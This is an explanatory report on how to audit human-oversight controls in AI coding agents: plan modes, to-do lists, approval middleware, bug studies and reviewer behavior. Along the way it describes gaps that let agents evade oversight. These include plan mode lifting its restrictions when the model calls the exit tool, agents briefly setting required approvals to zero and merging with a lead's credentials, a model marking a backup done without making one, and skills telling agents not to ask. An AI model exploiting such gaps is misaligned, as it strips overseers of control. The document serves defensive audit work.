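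LangChain's later code largely matches this description. Supermodel Tools' *TodoListMiddleware Class* reproduces the Python source as of February 2026. The `write_todos` function takes the model's list, stores it in the agent's state and returns a message that repeats it. It doesn't wait for a person or check whether an item marked completed is complete. The only rule the component enforces is that the model may call the tool no more than once per turn, because each call replaces the whole list. The constructor shown in LangChain's *TodoListMiddleware* accepts two settings, a system prompt and a tool description, and both are text for the model.

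"No-op" is slightly too strong, since the calling program can display the stored list and the model reads the returned message next. That message can improve the agent's work, because after a hundred tool calls the original request is far back in the conversation, and rewriting the list puts the remaining steps in front of the model again.

*fix(langchain): neutralize write_todos tool message* (Hollon, 2026) proposed replacing the repeated list in this message with a short acknowledgment. When every item was marked "completed", some models, notably Claude Sonnet 4.6, took the message as a cue to wrap up and wrote an empty recap instead of the answer the user wanted.

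Newer models seem to need the list less. Deep Agents 0.7, released in July 2026, no longer includes the tool by default. Runkle (2026) reports in *Deep Agents v0.7* that tests on three models gave slightly better results at lower cost without it, but still recommends it for long tasks, for weaker models and for products that need to show progress to a user. The coding agent Amp has dropped its to-do feature entirely because, according to Amp's *TODOs Are Done*, Claude Opus 4.5 kept track of its work without one. LangChain's changelog notes that the Deep Agents profile for OpenAI's Codex models still switches the tool on. An auditor therefore has to check the version and the model to determine whether an agent keeps a list.

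A person who sees a worrying item on a to-do list may be able to interrupt the run in time, but the list provides no other control. Suppose it reads "back up the customer table" and then "delete old records". The model can mark the backup as completed without having made one, and whether the deletion runs immediately or waits for approval depends on the deletion tool's approval settings. A developer could require approval for `write_todos`, so that a person sees each new list before the program stores it, but the deletion would still depend on its own settings. To guarantee the order, the program needs a check that blocks the deletion until it has a record of a successful backup.

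### Gemini CLI's plan mode

Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a read-only mode in which the agent cannot modify any files except its own plans.

The program enforces most of this in code. According to Gemini CLI's *Plan Mode*, a built-in file, `plan.toml`, defines the restrictions, and a policy engine applies them to tool calls. The agent can read files, search, ask the user questions and start two research sub-agents. It can write only Markdown files, and only in the folder for plans. It needs the user's confirmation to fetch a web page or use a read-only tool from an MCP server. An auditor can check this by reading the policy file and confirming that every tool call passes through the engine.

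Users can change the restrictions, however. Any policy rule that does not name particular modes applies in plan mode too. If a user has a general rule that allows `npm test`, the agent can run that command while planning, and the command executes whatever script the project defines as its tests. A user can also allow every MCP tool labeled read-only to run without confirmation, and the mode's safety then depends on whether the server operators labeled their tools accurately. An audit of plan mode therefore has to include the user's own rules.

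If a user tells Gemini CLI to always allow a tool during normal work, that permission does not apply in plan mode. But a permanent approval given in plan mode applies in every mode, including after the plan has been approved and the agent has started making changes.

In Gemini CLI, the agent asks to leave plan mode by calling a tool named `exit_plan_mode`. According to the reference page for Gemini CLI's planning tools, the program then confirms that the plan file is in the right folder and is not empty, and shows the plan to the user. If the user rejects it, the agent stays in plan mode and receives the user's comments. If the user approves it, the program marks the plan as approved and switches to either the default mode or the mode that accepts file edits automatically, whichever the user chose. The user can also leave plan mode with a keyboard shortcut, without approving any plan.

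Approving a plan can also change which model the agent uses, so the model that carries out the plan may not be the one that wrote it. With automatic model selection, Gemini CLI sends planning requests to a more capable model and switches to a faster one when it detects an approved plan.

When Gemini CLI runs unattended, nobody approves the plan. The policy engine approves `exit_plan_mode` automatically, and the program switches to YOLO mode, which approves everything. Google's example starts a run in plan mode and asks for an analysis of telemetry and suggestions for improvement. The read-only restriction ends when the model calls the exit tool, so the run could make changes even though the prompt asks only for analysis and suggestions. A company that relies on plan mode in automated jobs should check for this transition first. It should also check which product its staff use, because Google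 replaced Gemini CLI with Antigravity CLI for unpaid and Google One users in June 2026.

### Plan modes in Codex and Claude Code

*Planning Mode in Practice* (2026), an independent guide to Codex CLI, describes three modes. In Plan mode, the agent reads, searches and asks questions but changes nothing until the user approves its plan. In Pair mode, the agent asks for approval of each action, and in Execute mode it is fully autonomous. The user can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut.

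At least part of the restriction in Plan mode is an instruction to the model. Under the text in *plan prompt (#9975)*, a change to the Codex source, the model may take "non-mutating" actions but not "mutating" ones, and it must treat a request to carry something out as a request to plan it. The model has to judge which commands are mutating, and this is not always obvious, since running a project's tests can create or change files.

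The auditor should look for code that restricts the tools or the sandbox when Plan mode begins. In Codex CLI, Plan mode might turn on the read-only permission setting, or it might leave the user's existing permissions in place.

Users who ask for an enforced restriction may be offered an instruction instead. In *Plan Mode in Codex. Similar to Claude code*, a request on OpenAI's forum, jon.power asked for a switch that would keep Codex from editing files until the user approved a plan. The reply was that a plan mode workflow already existed, and that the user could instruct Codex to inspect the repository and ask questions.

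It may also be unclear what the user has approved. Another change to the Codex prompt, *plan mode*, added a checkpoint at which the model presents a summary of three to five bullet points before the full plan. The only option listed was "Approve", and a user who wanted something different had to select "None of the above". The same change addressed a fault that could make the question "Implement this plan?" appear too early. Because an approval in a trace from that version could refer to a summary or to an unfinished plan, an auditor should recover the text that was on the screen.

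In December 2025, Claude Code's plan mode relied even more clearly on instructions, according to Ronacher's *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025). The agent could still use the file-editing tool, and apparently wrote the plan with it, although Ronacher had expected the program to make the tools read-only. Ronacher found no enforcement beyond repeated messages instructing the model not to edit anything else.

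In that version, the model could enter plan mode itself. To leave, it called a tool that displayed the plan and prompted the user to approve it. The confirmation screen sometimes appeared with an error message that no plan existed. After approval, the agent read the plan file and began work.

These observations are a year old, and Claude Code changes quickly. Barbaste and colleagues found that harnesses were moving rules about behavior from prompts into configuration during the first half of 2026, so the current version may enforce more. There is no official repository to read, but outsiders can test Claude Code by asking for an edit in plan mode. A refusal by the model would look much like a refusal by the program, so the test is informative only if the model attempts the edit and Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts are ruled out as the reason the edit failed.

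Other programs show why the name of a mode or tool proves little. Rombaut found that OpenCode's planning agent loses its editing tools for most files but keeps a shell, so it can still change those files. In Cline, the model switches between planning and acting modes by calling a tool, so an auditor has to check whether a person must confirm the switch. Docker's agent software and Gemini CLI both have a tool called `exit_plan_mode`, but Docker's only reports that the plan is ready for review. Docker's *Session Plan Tool* explains that the tool does not ask for approval and that the surrounding application decides what happens next.

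### A fourth step

Tabnine's *plan mode* documentation for its commercial coding assistant states that "only after approval does the agent begin making changes, following the approved plan". An auditor can examine the transition out of plan mode to check that changes begin only after approval. To support the claim that the agent follows the plan, the program would have to compare each later action with what the person approved.

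Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a phone number to a sign-up form. The agent proposes a plan:

1. Add the field to `form.py`.
2. Add a test to `test_form.py`.
3. Run the tests.

The developer approves the plan. The agent makes both edits and runs the tests, which fail because the database has no column for phone numbers. The model now needs a fourth step. It might edit `schema.py`, the file that defines the database, or run a shell command that alters the database directly, but neither step is in the plan.

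| Controls after approval | Edit to `schema.py` | Command that alters the database |
|---|---|---|
| A to-do list and no approval step | Runs | Runs |
| Gemini CLI, asking before each edit | Asks | Asks |
| Gemini CLI, accepting edits automatically | Runs | Asks |
| Gemini CLI, unattended | Runs | Runs |
| A program that compares each call with the plan | Asks | Asks |

The rows for Gemini CLI assume that the user has no rules or earlier approvals that cover these calls. Gemini CLI decides whether to ask based on the type of tool and the current mode, so it would also have asked about running the tests, even though the developer had already approved that step. The documented behavior of `exit_plan_mode` is to change the mode and mark the plan as approved. It does not include comparing later calls with the plan. With automatic edits, the developer might not discover the change to `schema.py`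 until they read the finished work.

The plan would limit execution if, for example, the program checked every call that can change something against the approved steps before running it, and stopped to ask when the call matched none of them.

An auditor who suspects that a framework holds the agent to its approved plan should look for code that reads the plan after the model calls a tool and before the call executes. This check must cover every route to the action, and the agent must not be able to edit the approved copy. Gemini CLI's documentation mentions using an approved plan to select a model, but that doesn't limit what the model may do.

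How tightly a plan binds the agent depends largely on how strictly the program matches calls to steps. If it compares only tool names, the edit to `schema.py` passes because the plan includes edits. Comparing the file as well would catch it. Comparing the exact text of each edit would be stricter still, but the plan would have to contain the finished code, and a small correction would need a new approval.

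Ordinary code can make these comparisons only if the plan is structured. The plans in Gemini CLI and Claude Code are Markdown documents written for people, so a program cannot reliably tell whether "update the form" includes a change to the database. A developer could have a second model make that judgment, but it would have the same weaknesses as any other model reviewer.

Even strict matching would not fully protect the database in this example. Step 3 runs `test_form.py`, the test that the agent wrote in step 2. If the agent put a command that alters the database into that file, step 3 would run it even though every tool call matched the approved plan. To prevent this, the developer would need to read the test before it ran, or run it in a sandbox that cannot reach the real database.

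There are good reasons not to bind an agent this tightly. Agents learn about a project as they work, and the developer in the example probably wants the database column. A program that stopped at every departure from the plan could produce as many prompts as one with no plan. A looser plan still lets a person correct a misunderstanding before the agent changes anything. But the maker of a program with a looser plan should claim only that a person approves a plan before work begins, and should rely on approval steps and sandboxing to limit the work.

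If the program doesn't compare the plan with the trace, a person can do so afterward, provided that both still exist. Gemini CLI deletes session data, including plans, after 30 days by default. For organizations that must keep plans, its guide includes an example hook that copies each approved plan to cloud storage. The script looks for the plan's name in an argument called `plan_filename`, but the argument is listed as `plan_path` on Gemini CLI's reference page. If the reference page is right for the installed version, the script copies nothing and lets the agent continue without an error. Approving a test plan and checking that a copy arrives would show whether the hook works.

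## How often documentation, code and auditors disagree

An audit can reveal mismatches such as the conflicting names in Google's plan mode documentation. Researchers have counted documentation faults in agent frameworks, but their counts come from bug reports and do not show how often oversight controls fail. Auditors also misread code, and some have published corrections.

### Four kinds of mismatch

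A documented control may be missing from the running program, or have no effect. In AutoGen issue 1919, a developer reported that "termination on the receiving agent doesn't terminate the program". *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as a termination failure, in which agents keep running after meeting a valid stopping condition. The issue is closed, but that does not prove that anyone fixed it, since Rehman and colleagues found that projects closed some issues automatically because of inactivity, low priority or high complexity. An auditor should look for a linked code change and test termination on the installed version.

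Records can also be incomplete. In AutoGen issue 6531, the log entry for a model call left out the tools available to the model, so a reviewer could not tell from that entry which actions the model could have chosen. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) includes this issue in a sample of bugs that maintainers had fixed by August 2025.

A control may also depend on a condition that the documentation leaves out. CrewAI has an option that makes a team of agents plan its work first. In issue 2647, a user turned it on for agents running on models from companies other than OpenAI and got an authentication error, because CrewAI was calling OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to write the plan. The documentation did not mention that this required an OpenAI key. A user who already had a key set up would probably have seen no error, and would not have known that OpenAI was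 receiving the planning request. This issue is in the same sample of fixed bugs, and the researchers attribute it to documentation, so an auditor should check whether the fix changed the planner or only its description. LangChain, by contrast, documents that a changed condition can cancel a reviewer's rejection.

Sometimes the documentation was correct when written, but the control has since changed. According to LangChain's guide to human review, per-call approval requires version 1.5.18 or later of the Python package. A company using an earlier version could truthfully write that when one call needs review, no tool from that turn runs until the reviewer answers. That statement becomes false if a developer upgrades and turns on per-call approval. LangChain elsewhere gives 1.4.6 as the version that introduced this option, so an auditor should confirm which package a version number refers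 to and look for the option in the installed copy.

Renamed settings can also mislead an auditor. Barbaste and colleagues found that Mistral Vibe had renamed the setting that skips approval prompts from `auto_approve` to `bypass_tool_permissions`, which is the name in version 2.19.1. An auditor who searches a current settings file for the old name will find nothing and may wrongly conclude that the prompts are on.

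Finally, the code may do something the documentation does not describe. The description of the approval map in LangChain's guide does not mention that the February 2026 Python code let a tool run without review if the tool's list of decisions was empty. The current release may behave differently. Undocumented behavior can also protect users, but a buyer should not rely on it, because the maker could remove it without notice.

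### What three bug studies counted

Zhang, Zhang and Tan collected closed bug reports from LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents, and kept those with a linked code change. They randomly sampled 100 of LangChain's 419 reports so that LangChain would not dominate the set. They then read 501 reports by hand, which left 409 fixed bugs. Two of the researchers independently classified the causes of these bugs.

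They attributed 51 bugs, or 12.47 percent, to documentation. In 32 of these an example was wrong, in 10 the documentation omitted a constraint, and in 9 a description was out of date. The share ranged from about 8 percent for LangChain and LangGraph together to 23 percent for SmolAgents. None of the documentation fixes came with a test, whereas 44 percent of all fixes did. Running the published examples automatically would probably have caught many of the wrong ones, but would be less likely to reveal an omitted constraint.

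Two smaller groups in the same sample are more relevant to oversight. In 14 bugs the framework silently ignored a user's setting, and in 12 it produced an incomplete or incorrect trace. The researchers' example of an ignored setting concerns graphics processors, but an approval setting could fail in the same way.

In *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026) started with a much larger sample of 15,822 issues from AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT, dated January 2023 to March 2026. They kept those labelled as bugs, and five experts then removed unsuitable reports. Of the remaining 5,669, 76.0 percent described incorrect functionality, and 25.6 percent had causes related to programming interfaces. The sample includes reported failures caused by faults in the framework, incorrect use of it or unsuitable configuration.

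The experts excluded theoretical security advisories that did not describe an observed failure. An auditor's report of a way around an approval step might therefore not count if it came from reading the code and nobody had seen it happen.

Rehman and colleagues studied 21 projects in which several agents work together. They used a language model to select 2,335 of 22,848 closed issues, and one researcher then reviewed the selection and narrowed it to 944. Problems with coordinating and running the agents made up 22.0 percent of these, and documentation issues made up 2.8 percent, or about 26. The 944 issues also include feature requests, one of which asked AutoGen for a way to observe agents' actions, the tools they used and the data they accessed.

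| | Zhang, Zhang and Tan | Zhu, Mu and colleagues | Rehman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final sample | 409 fixed bugs | 5,669 bug reports | 944 multi-agent issues |
| Projects | 5 | 5 | 21 |
| Includes open reports | No | Yes | No |
| Includes feature requests | No | No, counted separately | Yes |
| Main figure here | 12.47% had a documentation fault as their cause | 76.00% had incorrect functionality as their symptom | 2.8% had documentation as the reported problem |

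### Why these percentages are not failure rates

The difference between 12.47 and 2.8 percent does not show that multi-agent projects have better documentation. Zhang, Zhang and Tan classified the causes of bugs, while Rehman and colleagues classified the problems that people reported and recorded causes separately. In the CrewAI case, a documentation fault caused the problem, but the user reported an authentication error. Rehman and colleagues also discarded problems that involved only one agent, including any documentation faults among them.

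Which bug symptom is most common depends on the sample and the definitions. Zhang, Zhang and Tan found that 54 percent of bugs caused a crash or an error message. Zhu, Mu and colleagues classified 76 percent of reports as incorrect functionality, although four of the five frameworks were the same in both studies.

None of these studies started with a list of oversight controls and tested each one. Suppose two frameworks each document ten controls, one of which does not work. The maintainers fix that control along with 19 other bugs in the first framework and 199 in the second. The broken control accounts for 5 percent of the first framework's fixed bugs and 0.5 percent of the second's, but 10 percent of the controls failed in each.

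Bug reports also depend on someone noticing the problem. A crash interrupts the user, but a missing approval prompt may go unnoticed. Some faults occur only when a model replies in an unusual format, so users of other models may never encounter them. To estimate a failure rate, an auditor would have to list the oversight claims first, test each one under stated settings, and report the failures as a share of that list.

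### When a mismatch affects the run

A mismatch found by reading may make no difference when the agent runs. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*. They studied skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and other files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They examined 575 skills with a tool that combines fixed checks with language models, and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies by hand. About two thirds of the skills had at least one.

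The researchers then built 49 tasks, each around one inconsistency. Three models attempted every task three times without the skill, three times with the original skill, and three times with a version that fixed only the task's inconsistency. A program scored each result by the share of checks it passed.

| Model | Score with original skill | Score with repaired skill | Gain | Runs that followed the inconsistency into failure |
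|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 0.136 | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.707 | 0.792 | 0.085 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.023 | 12% |

The agents read the skill in 97.1 percent of the 441 paired runs, so the models differed mainly in what they did afterward. In 56 percent of its runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash triggered the faulty behavior but still passed the related checks. It scored the same with both versions of the skill on 30 of the 49 tasks.

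The type of inconsistency also mattered. In 41 of the 97 runs that failed after the agent followed an inconsistency, the documentation described something the code did not provide. When the documentation and the code contradicted each other, the agents recovered in 13 of 18 cases.

These results are a good reason not to rank skills by their number of inconsistencies. They do not show how often an inconsistency causes harm in ordinary use, because the researchers designed each task so that the most direct solution used the faulty part.

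The results also apply only partly to oversight. A capable model can complete a task despite a wrong instruction, but it cannot supply an approval prompt that the program lacks. The experiment measured whether the output was correct, but oversight auditors need to know whether a person had the chance to decide, and an agent that skipped the approval step could still produce a correct result.

Fan and colleagues' tool suppresses findings about undocumented capabilities by default, because these are usually harmless. An oversight auditor should keep them, because an undocumented capability may let an agent bypass approval.

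### When there is no claim to check

Many products' public documentation contains too little about safety to compare with the code. The AI Agent Index records public information about 30 prominent agents. In its latest edition, for 2025, 227 of 1,350 fields had no public information, and the gaps were concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with the systems around them. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 64 percent of the safety-related fields were empty for browser agents, which had the most autonomy, compared with 63 percent for enterprise agents and 43 percent for chat agents.

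A developer may build a control without describing it publicly, so an empty field does not mean the control is missing. If the agent is open source, an auditor can look for the control in the code.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, found a similar gap in 63 public sources, 46 of them research papers. The connection between the agent and its tools was clear in 40 sources, but only 6 made clear where a person or a policy could intervene, and only 2 clearly described how to recover from a wrong action. They chose sources for their detailed technical descriptions, so more typical documents might be even less clear. Like the Index, their study measures what the public can see, not which controls exist.

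### Errors in published audits

In July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues corrected several statements from the April edition of their study. That edition had described Codex CLI's policy rules as TOML, a format for settings files, but the rules had always been in Starlark. The difference matters to an auditor because a TOML file only stores values, while a Starlark file contains code that the program has to evaluate. A Codex CLI rule can also include examples of commands it should and should not match, which show an auditor what the rule's author intended. The program checks these examples when it reads the file.

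Another correction concerned a routine in Mistral Vibe that looked for text similar to what the model wanted to replace. The April edition had overstated its role. When the researchers reread version 2.7.5, they found that the routine only suggested the closest match in error messages and never applied an approximate edit. If it had, a person could have approved a change to one passage and the tool could have changed another. To avoid misjudging what a function does, a reader has to trace how the program uses its result.

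The April edition also omitted a memory plug-in that was already in the OpenClaw release it examined. Other revisions reflect changes in the software. The April edition contrasted Codex CLI with Claude Code because only Claude Code appeared to use a model to review approvals, but the July version of Codex CLI included Guardian. Another revision corrected a generalization from too few cases. The two largest of the original eight systems had sandboxes for several operating systems, which suggested that size and sandboxing were correlated. The researchers then added Hermes and OpenCode, which are about as large but have no operating-system sandbox of their own.

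Barbaste and colleagues could distinguish their own errors from later changes because they had kept the April snapshots. They now date their claims about features and counts, which can become outdated within weeks, and expect claims about a program's basic structure to last longer. They leave out line numbers, arguing that these would soon be obsolete. Rombaut avoids that problem by citing lines at pinned commits.

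### Second readers and AI assistants

An audit by one person has no built-in check on that person's judgment, and using an AI assistant does not necessarily add one. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Claude models both wrote and repeatedly audited the specifications for a system called AEGIS. The ninth audit round found no problems. The paper acknowledges that this result shows only internal consistency, because the writer and the auditor could share blind spots.

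One person also devised the study's seven categories and sorted the findings into them. A panel of language models later classified a subsample, but the paper rightly does not treat their agreement as a substitute for a second human reader.

The pilot by Rehman and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many relevant issues a model can miss. Two people and the model DeepSeek-R1 sorted the same 500 issues by relevance. The people settled on 102 as relevant, and the model selected 110. The model agreed with them on 452 issues, or 90.4 percent. These totals imply that it wrongly included 28 issues and missed 20, about a fifth of the relevant ones.

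The agreement rate looks high partly because most of the issues were irrelevant. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between readers, allows for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The people marked 20.4 percent of the issues as relevant and the model marked 22.0 percent, so *p*ₑ = 0.204 × 0.220 + 0.796 × 0.780, or about 0.666. Kappa is then (0.904 − 0.666) / (1 − 0.666), or about 0.71. The two people had a kappa of 0.82 with each other before they resolved their differences.

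In the full study, a person reviewed only the issues that the model had selected, so any relevant ones it missed were left out of the sample. An auditor who checks only the routes that an assistant reports would also miss any that it overlooked. Checking a random sample of the code that the assistant classified as irrelevant would give some idea of how much it misses.

People also disagree when they start classifying something new. In the study by Zhang, Zhang and Tan, average kappa was 0.68 in the first round. After the researchers discussed their disagreements and refined the categories, it rose to 0.96 in the second round and then stayed above 0.89. A low first score can be useful because it may be a sign that readers interpret a category, such as "requires approval", differently.

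In an oversight audit, a second reader should check the claim against the pinned commit and record an answer before learning what the first reader found. If both use AI assistants, choosing models from different developers may reduce the errors they share. Two readers can still agree on a wrong answer, so the auditor should also send any apparent failure to the project's maintainers, with the file and line number, and ask whether the code contains a check that both readers missed.

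## What the repository does not show about the product and its reviewer

A finding about the code applies only to the pinned commit, even if two readers and the maintainers agree on it. Before applying it to a product, an auditor needs separate evidence about the installed program or hosted service that customers use, the settings their organizations choose, and the people who answer the software's prompts.

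### Whether the inspected code is the code in use

The auditor first has to establish what the product contains. Barbaste and colleagues found no well-known agent library in the runtimes of eleven harnesses, so the product may not include one. The available source may also come from a different version. For Claude Code, their newest source was a March 2026 snapshot, which they warn may differ from version 2.1.206, the program Anthropic shipped in July. Version 2.1.295 later added a setting that blocks an action when a hook script fails. Someone who read only the March snapshot would wrongly conclude that customers don't have this setting.

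A vendor can also stop publishing its source. Gemini CLI is open source, but Google has not published the source of its successor, Antigravity CLI, which is distributed as a compiled program. Barbaste and colleagues, relying on public announcements, report that enterprise customers with Gemini Code Assist licences kept Gemini CLI and its updates. Google's customers may therefore be using different programs, and outsiders can read the source of only one. A finding about Gemini CLI's plan mode is at most a reason to test for the same behavior in Antigravity CLI.

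Even if the source is public and current, the auditor still has to connect it to the program that people run. A release helps a little, because it is a named version of the source and shows which code the maintainers say belongs to, for example, version 0.50.0. It does not show what is in the file that users download, because whoever built that file could have used different code.

A published package is the file users download, usually from a registry such as npm, which distributes JavaScript code. If the package is readable, the auditor can inspect it directly. LangChain's JavaScript package contains the approval middleware as readable code in a file called `hitl.js`, with a comment that names the original source file. The comment doesn't prove where the code came from, but the auditor can compare the two files. Compiled programs are much harder to read. For example, OpenAI writes Codex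 CLI in Rust, and users normally install it as machine code.

Reproducible builds solve this problem for compiled programs. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. The auditor can test this in four steps:

1. Retrieve the source at the pinned commit.
2. Install the versions of the compiler and other components that the vendor used.
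3. Build the program.
4. Compare its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, with the hash of the vendor's download.

A match between the auditor's build and the shipped program shows that the inspected source produces that program, so the auditor does not have to trust the vendor's build computer. A match would not reveal a compromised compiler that both builds used. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a timestamp or a slightly different compiler can change the file.

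A signed build record is quicker to check. The service that built the program signs a statement that a file with a certain hash came from a certain commit. The auditor verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the downloaded file, but has to trust the build service and whoever controls its signing key. The record also doesn't show whether the code in that commit is any good.

These methods work only if the auditor has a file to compare. The auditor can compute the hash of a copy installed on a customer's computer. If the product runs on the vendor's servers, the customer has no copy to hash, and the service may behave differently from the same library on a laptop.

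An undated forum post, *Interrupts on LangGraph Platform*, describes an agent that behaved differently locally and on LangChain's hosted platform. The agent proposed a plan, paused for the user's comments, revised the plan and paused again, repeating this until the user accepted it. This worked locally, but on the hosted platform the second pause showed the old plan, although the logs contained the revised one. This single report is unconfirmed and the cause has not been established, so the fault may have been in the user's own program. If the report is right, a person could approve one plan while the agent holds another. An auditor should therefore test at least two rounds of approval on the hosted service.

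The code in the post contains another step that is not in LangGraph's repository. After each pause, a language model was used to determine whether the user's reply accepted the plan. The agent could therefore proceed on a misinterpreted reply even if the interrupt worked perfectly.

### Settings and instruction files

A vendor can change a program's default settings, which many users keep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the earlier default, under which Claude Code asked users before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, with a model reviewing actions in the user's place. Users who had pinned another default kept it, and Enterprise customers initially had to opt in. In late August, the claim "Claude Code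 asks before it runs a command" could therefore be true for one customer and false for another running the same version.

An organization's Claude Code administrator can override these defaults by setting the starting mode for everyone or switching auto mode off. Garner Health made auto mode the default for its 550 employees. Anthropic reports that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had created a rule by June 2026 that allows some shell commands, and that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

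A settings file may not show which rules apply. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, but it leaves them in the file and applies them again when the user leaves auto mode. An auditor has to record the mode along with the rules.

In LangChain's JavaScript middleware, settings that the calling program supplies for a run override the developer's. If they include an approval map, it replaces the developer's entire map. For example, if the developer's map lists the email and payment tools but the run's map lists only email, payments run without review. If neither map exists, the middleware does nothing, even though a search of the product's code would find it installed.

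Some controls depend on components that the vendor hosts and can change without a new release. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research test auto mode with synthetic attacks, then gave the reviewing model more information about the environment it was protecting. The share of attacks the model missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. An outside test from before that change would have measured a weaker reviewer than customers have now. A later change could make the reviewer worse, so any finding about a hosted reviewer needs a date.

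Settings on a server can change and change back between two inspections. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of development with coding agents at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. The company's GitHub repository required someone other than the author to approve each change. On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. An auditor who checked the setting that morning and again that evening would have found it correct both times.

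Manji had to reconstruct the history of these settings from a change log and the agents' saved sessions, because the company's GitHub plan did not include API access to the organization's audit log. Agents made every rule change recorded in those sessions. They used the technical lead's account, which could both approve changes and administer the rule. An auditor should therefore ask who can change a control and whether the agent has access to that person's credentials.

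Instruction files are configuration as well, because the model reads them and may follow them. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) measured how often instructions about human oversight appear in 1.53 million distinct English-language agent skills from public GitHub repositories. Sanko and Tian labeled 2,097 passages by hand, with a language model as a second reader for some, and used most of the passages to train a classifier. The classifier found at least one instruction that reduces oversight in 5.8 percent of the skills and at least one that increases it in 16.9 percent.

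On 400 passages held out of its training, the classifier found 61 percent of the instructions that reduce oversight, and 70 percent of the passages it flagged contained such an instruction. It missed more instructions than it wrongly flagged, so the 5.8 percent figure is more likely to be too low than too high. The figure does not measure how many agents loaded these skills or followed the instructions.

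A skill can cancel a control that exists only as an instruction elsewhere. An audit of the vendor's repository would miss this if the customer installed the skill from another source. The auditor should collect the skills and instruction files from the customer's installation and test the enforced controls with those files in place.

### How people respond to approval requests

The code can show that a program waits for a person, but not what that person does. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers oversaw agents by setting limits in advance, planning with them, watching them work, and reviewing the results.

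The developers rarely watched agents work, and most never set out to read an agent's reasoning in real time. Some kept the agent's default settings, and one used an agent that another team had set up. When reviewing the results, several treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. This is risky with a program such as Gemini CLI, whose documentation does not describe any check of later actions against the approved plan.

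The interviews are more than a year old and most of the participants were experienced programmers, so the interviews show that these habits exist but not how common they are. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They asked about seven types of action, including running destructive commands, and 64 percent of the developers said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share for a single type ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet and other connected services.

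Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review their agents' actions carefully. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. A company's strict code review is therefore poor evidence that its staff read permission prompts. Code review also happens too late to prevent an agent from deleting a file, and may never reveal the deletion if the file was outside the project.

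Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 percent, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers. All these answers are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

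The same person may also be careful at one time and careless at another. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants' scrutiny depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was, how much time they had and what the action could do. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and should not count as a lasting preference. A harness that turns a habit of clicking "yes" into a permanent permission may therefore record a decision the user never consciously made.

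By Anthropic's measurement, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but this figure alone doesn't show that they are careless. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. The share of dangerous actions that reviewers stop is a more useful measure.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the displayed text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

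Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped 6 that auto mode would have allowed, which leaves 110 dangerous commands that would have passed both.

Anthropic published this study to support a change to its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. The 13.6 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for a bank's engineers working on its systems. The low rate after 50 prompts is still a good reason to ask how many prompts a reviewer sees in a day. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they are shown, although some probably do so because they want a better plan, not because the plan is dangerous.

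Some prompts contain too little information for even a careful reviewer to judge what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in production systems show only a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80 and uninformative prompts to 31, with some overlap. In one example, the prompt showed `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it meant approving everything in that script. An auditor can use the repository to see exactly what a prompt displays and judge whether a person could tell from it what would happen.

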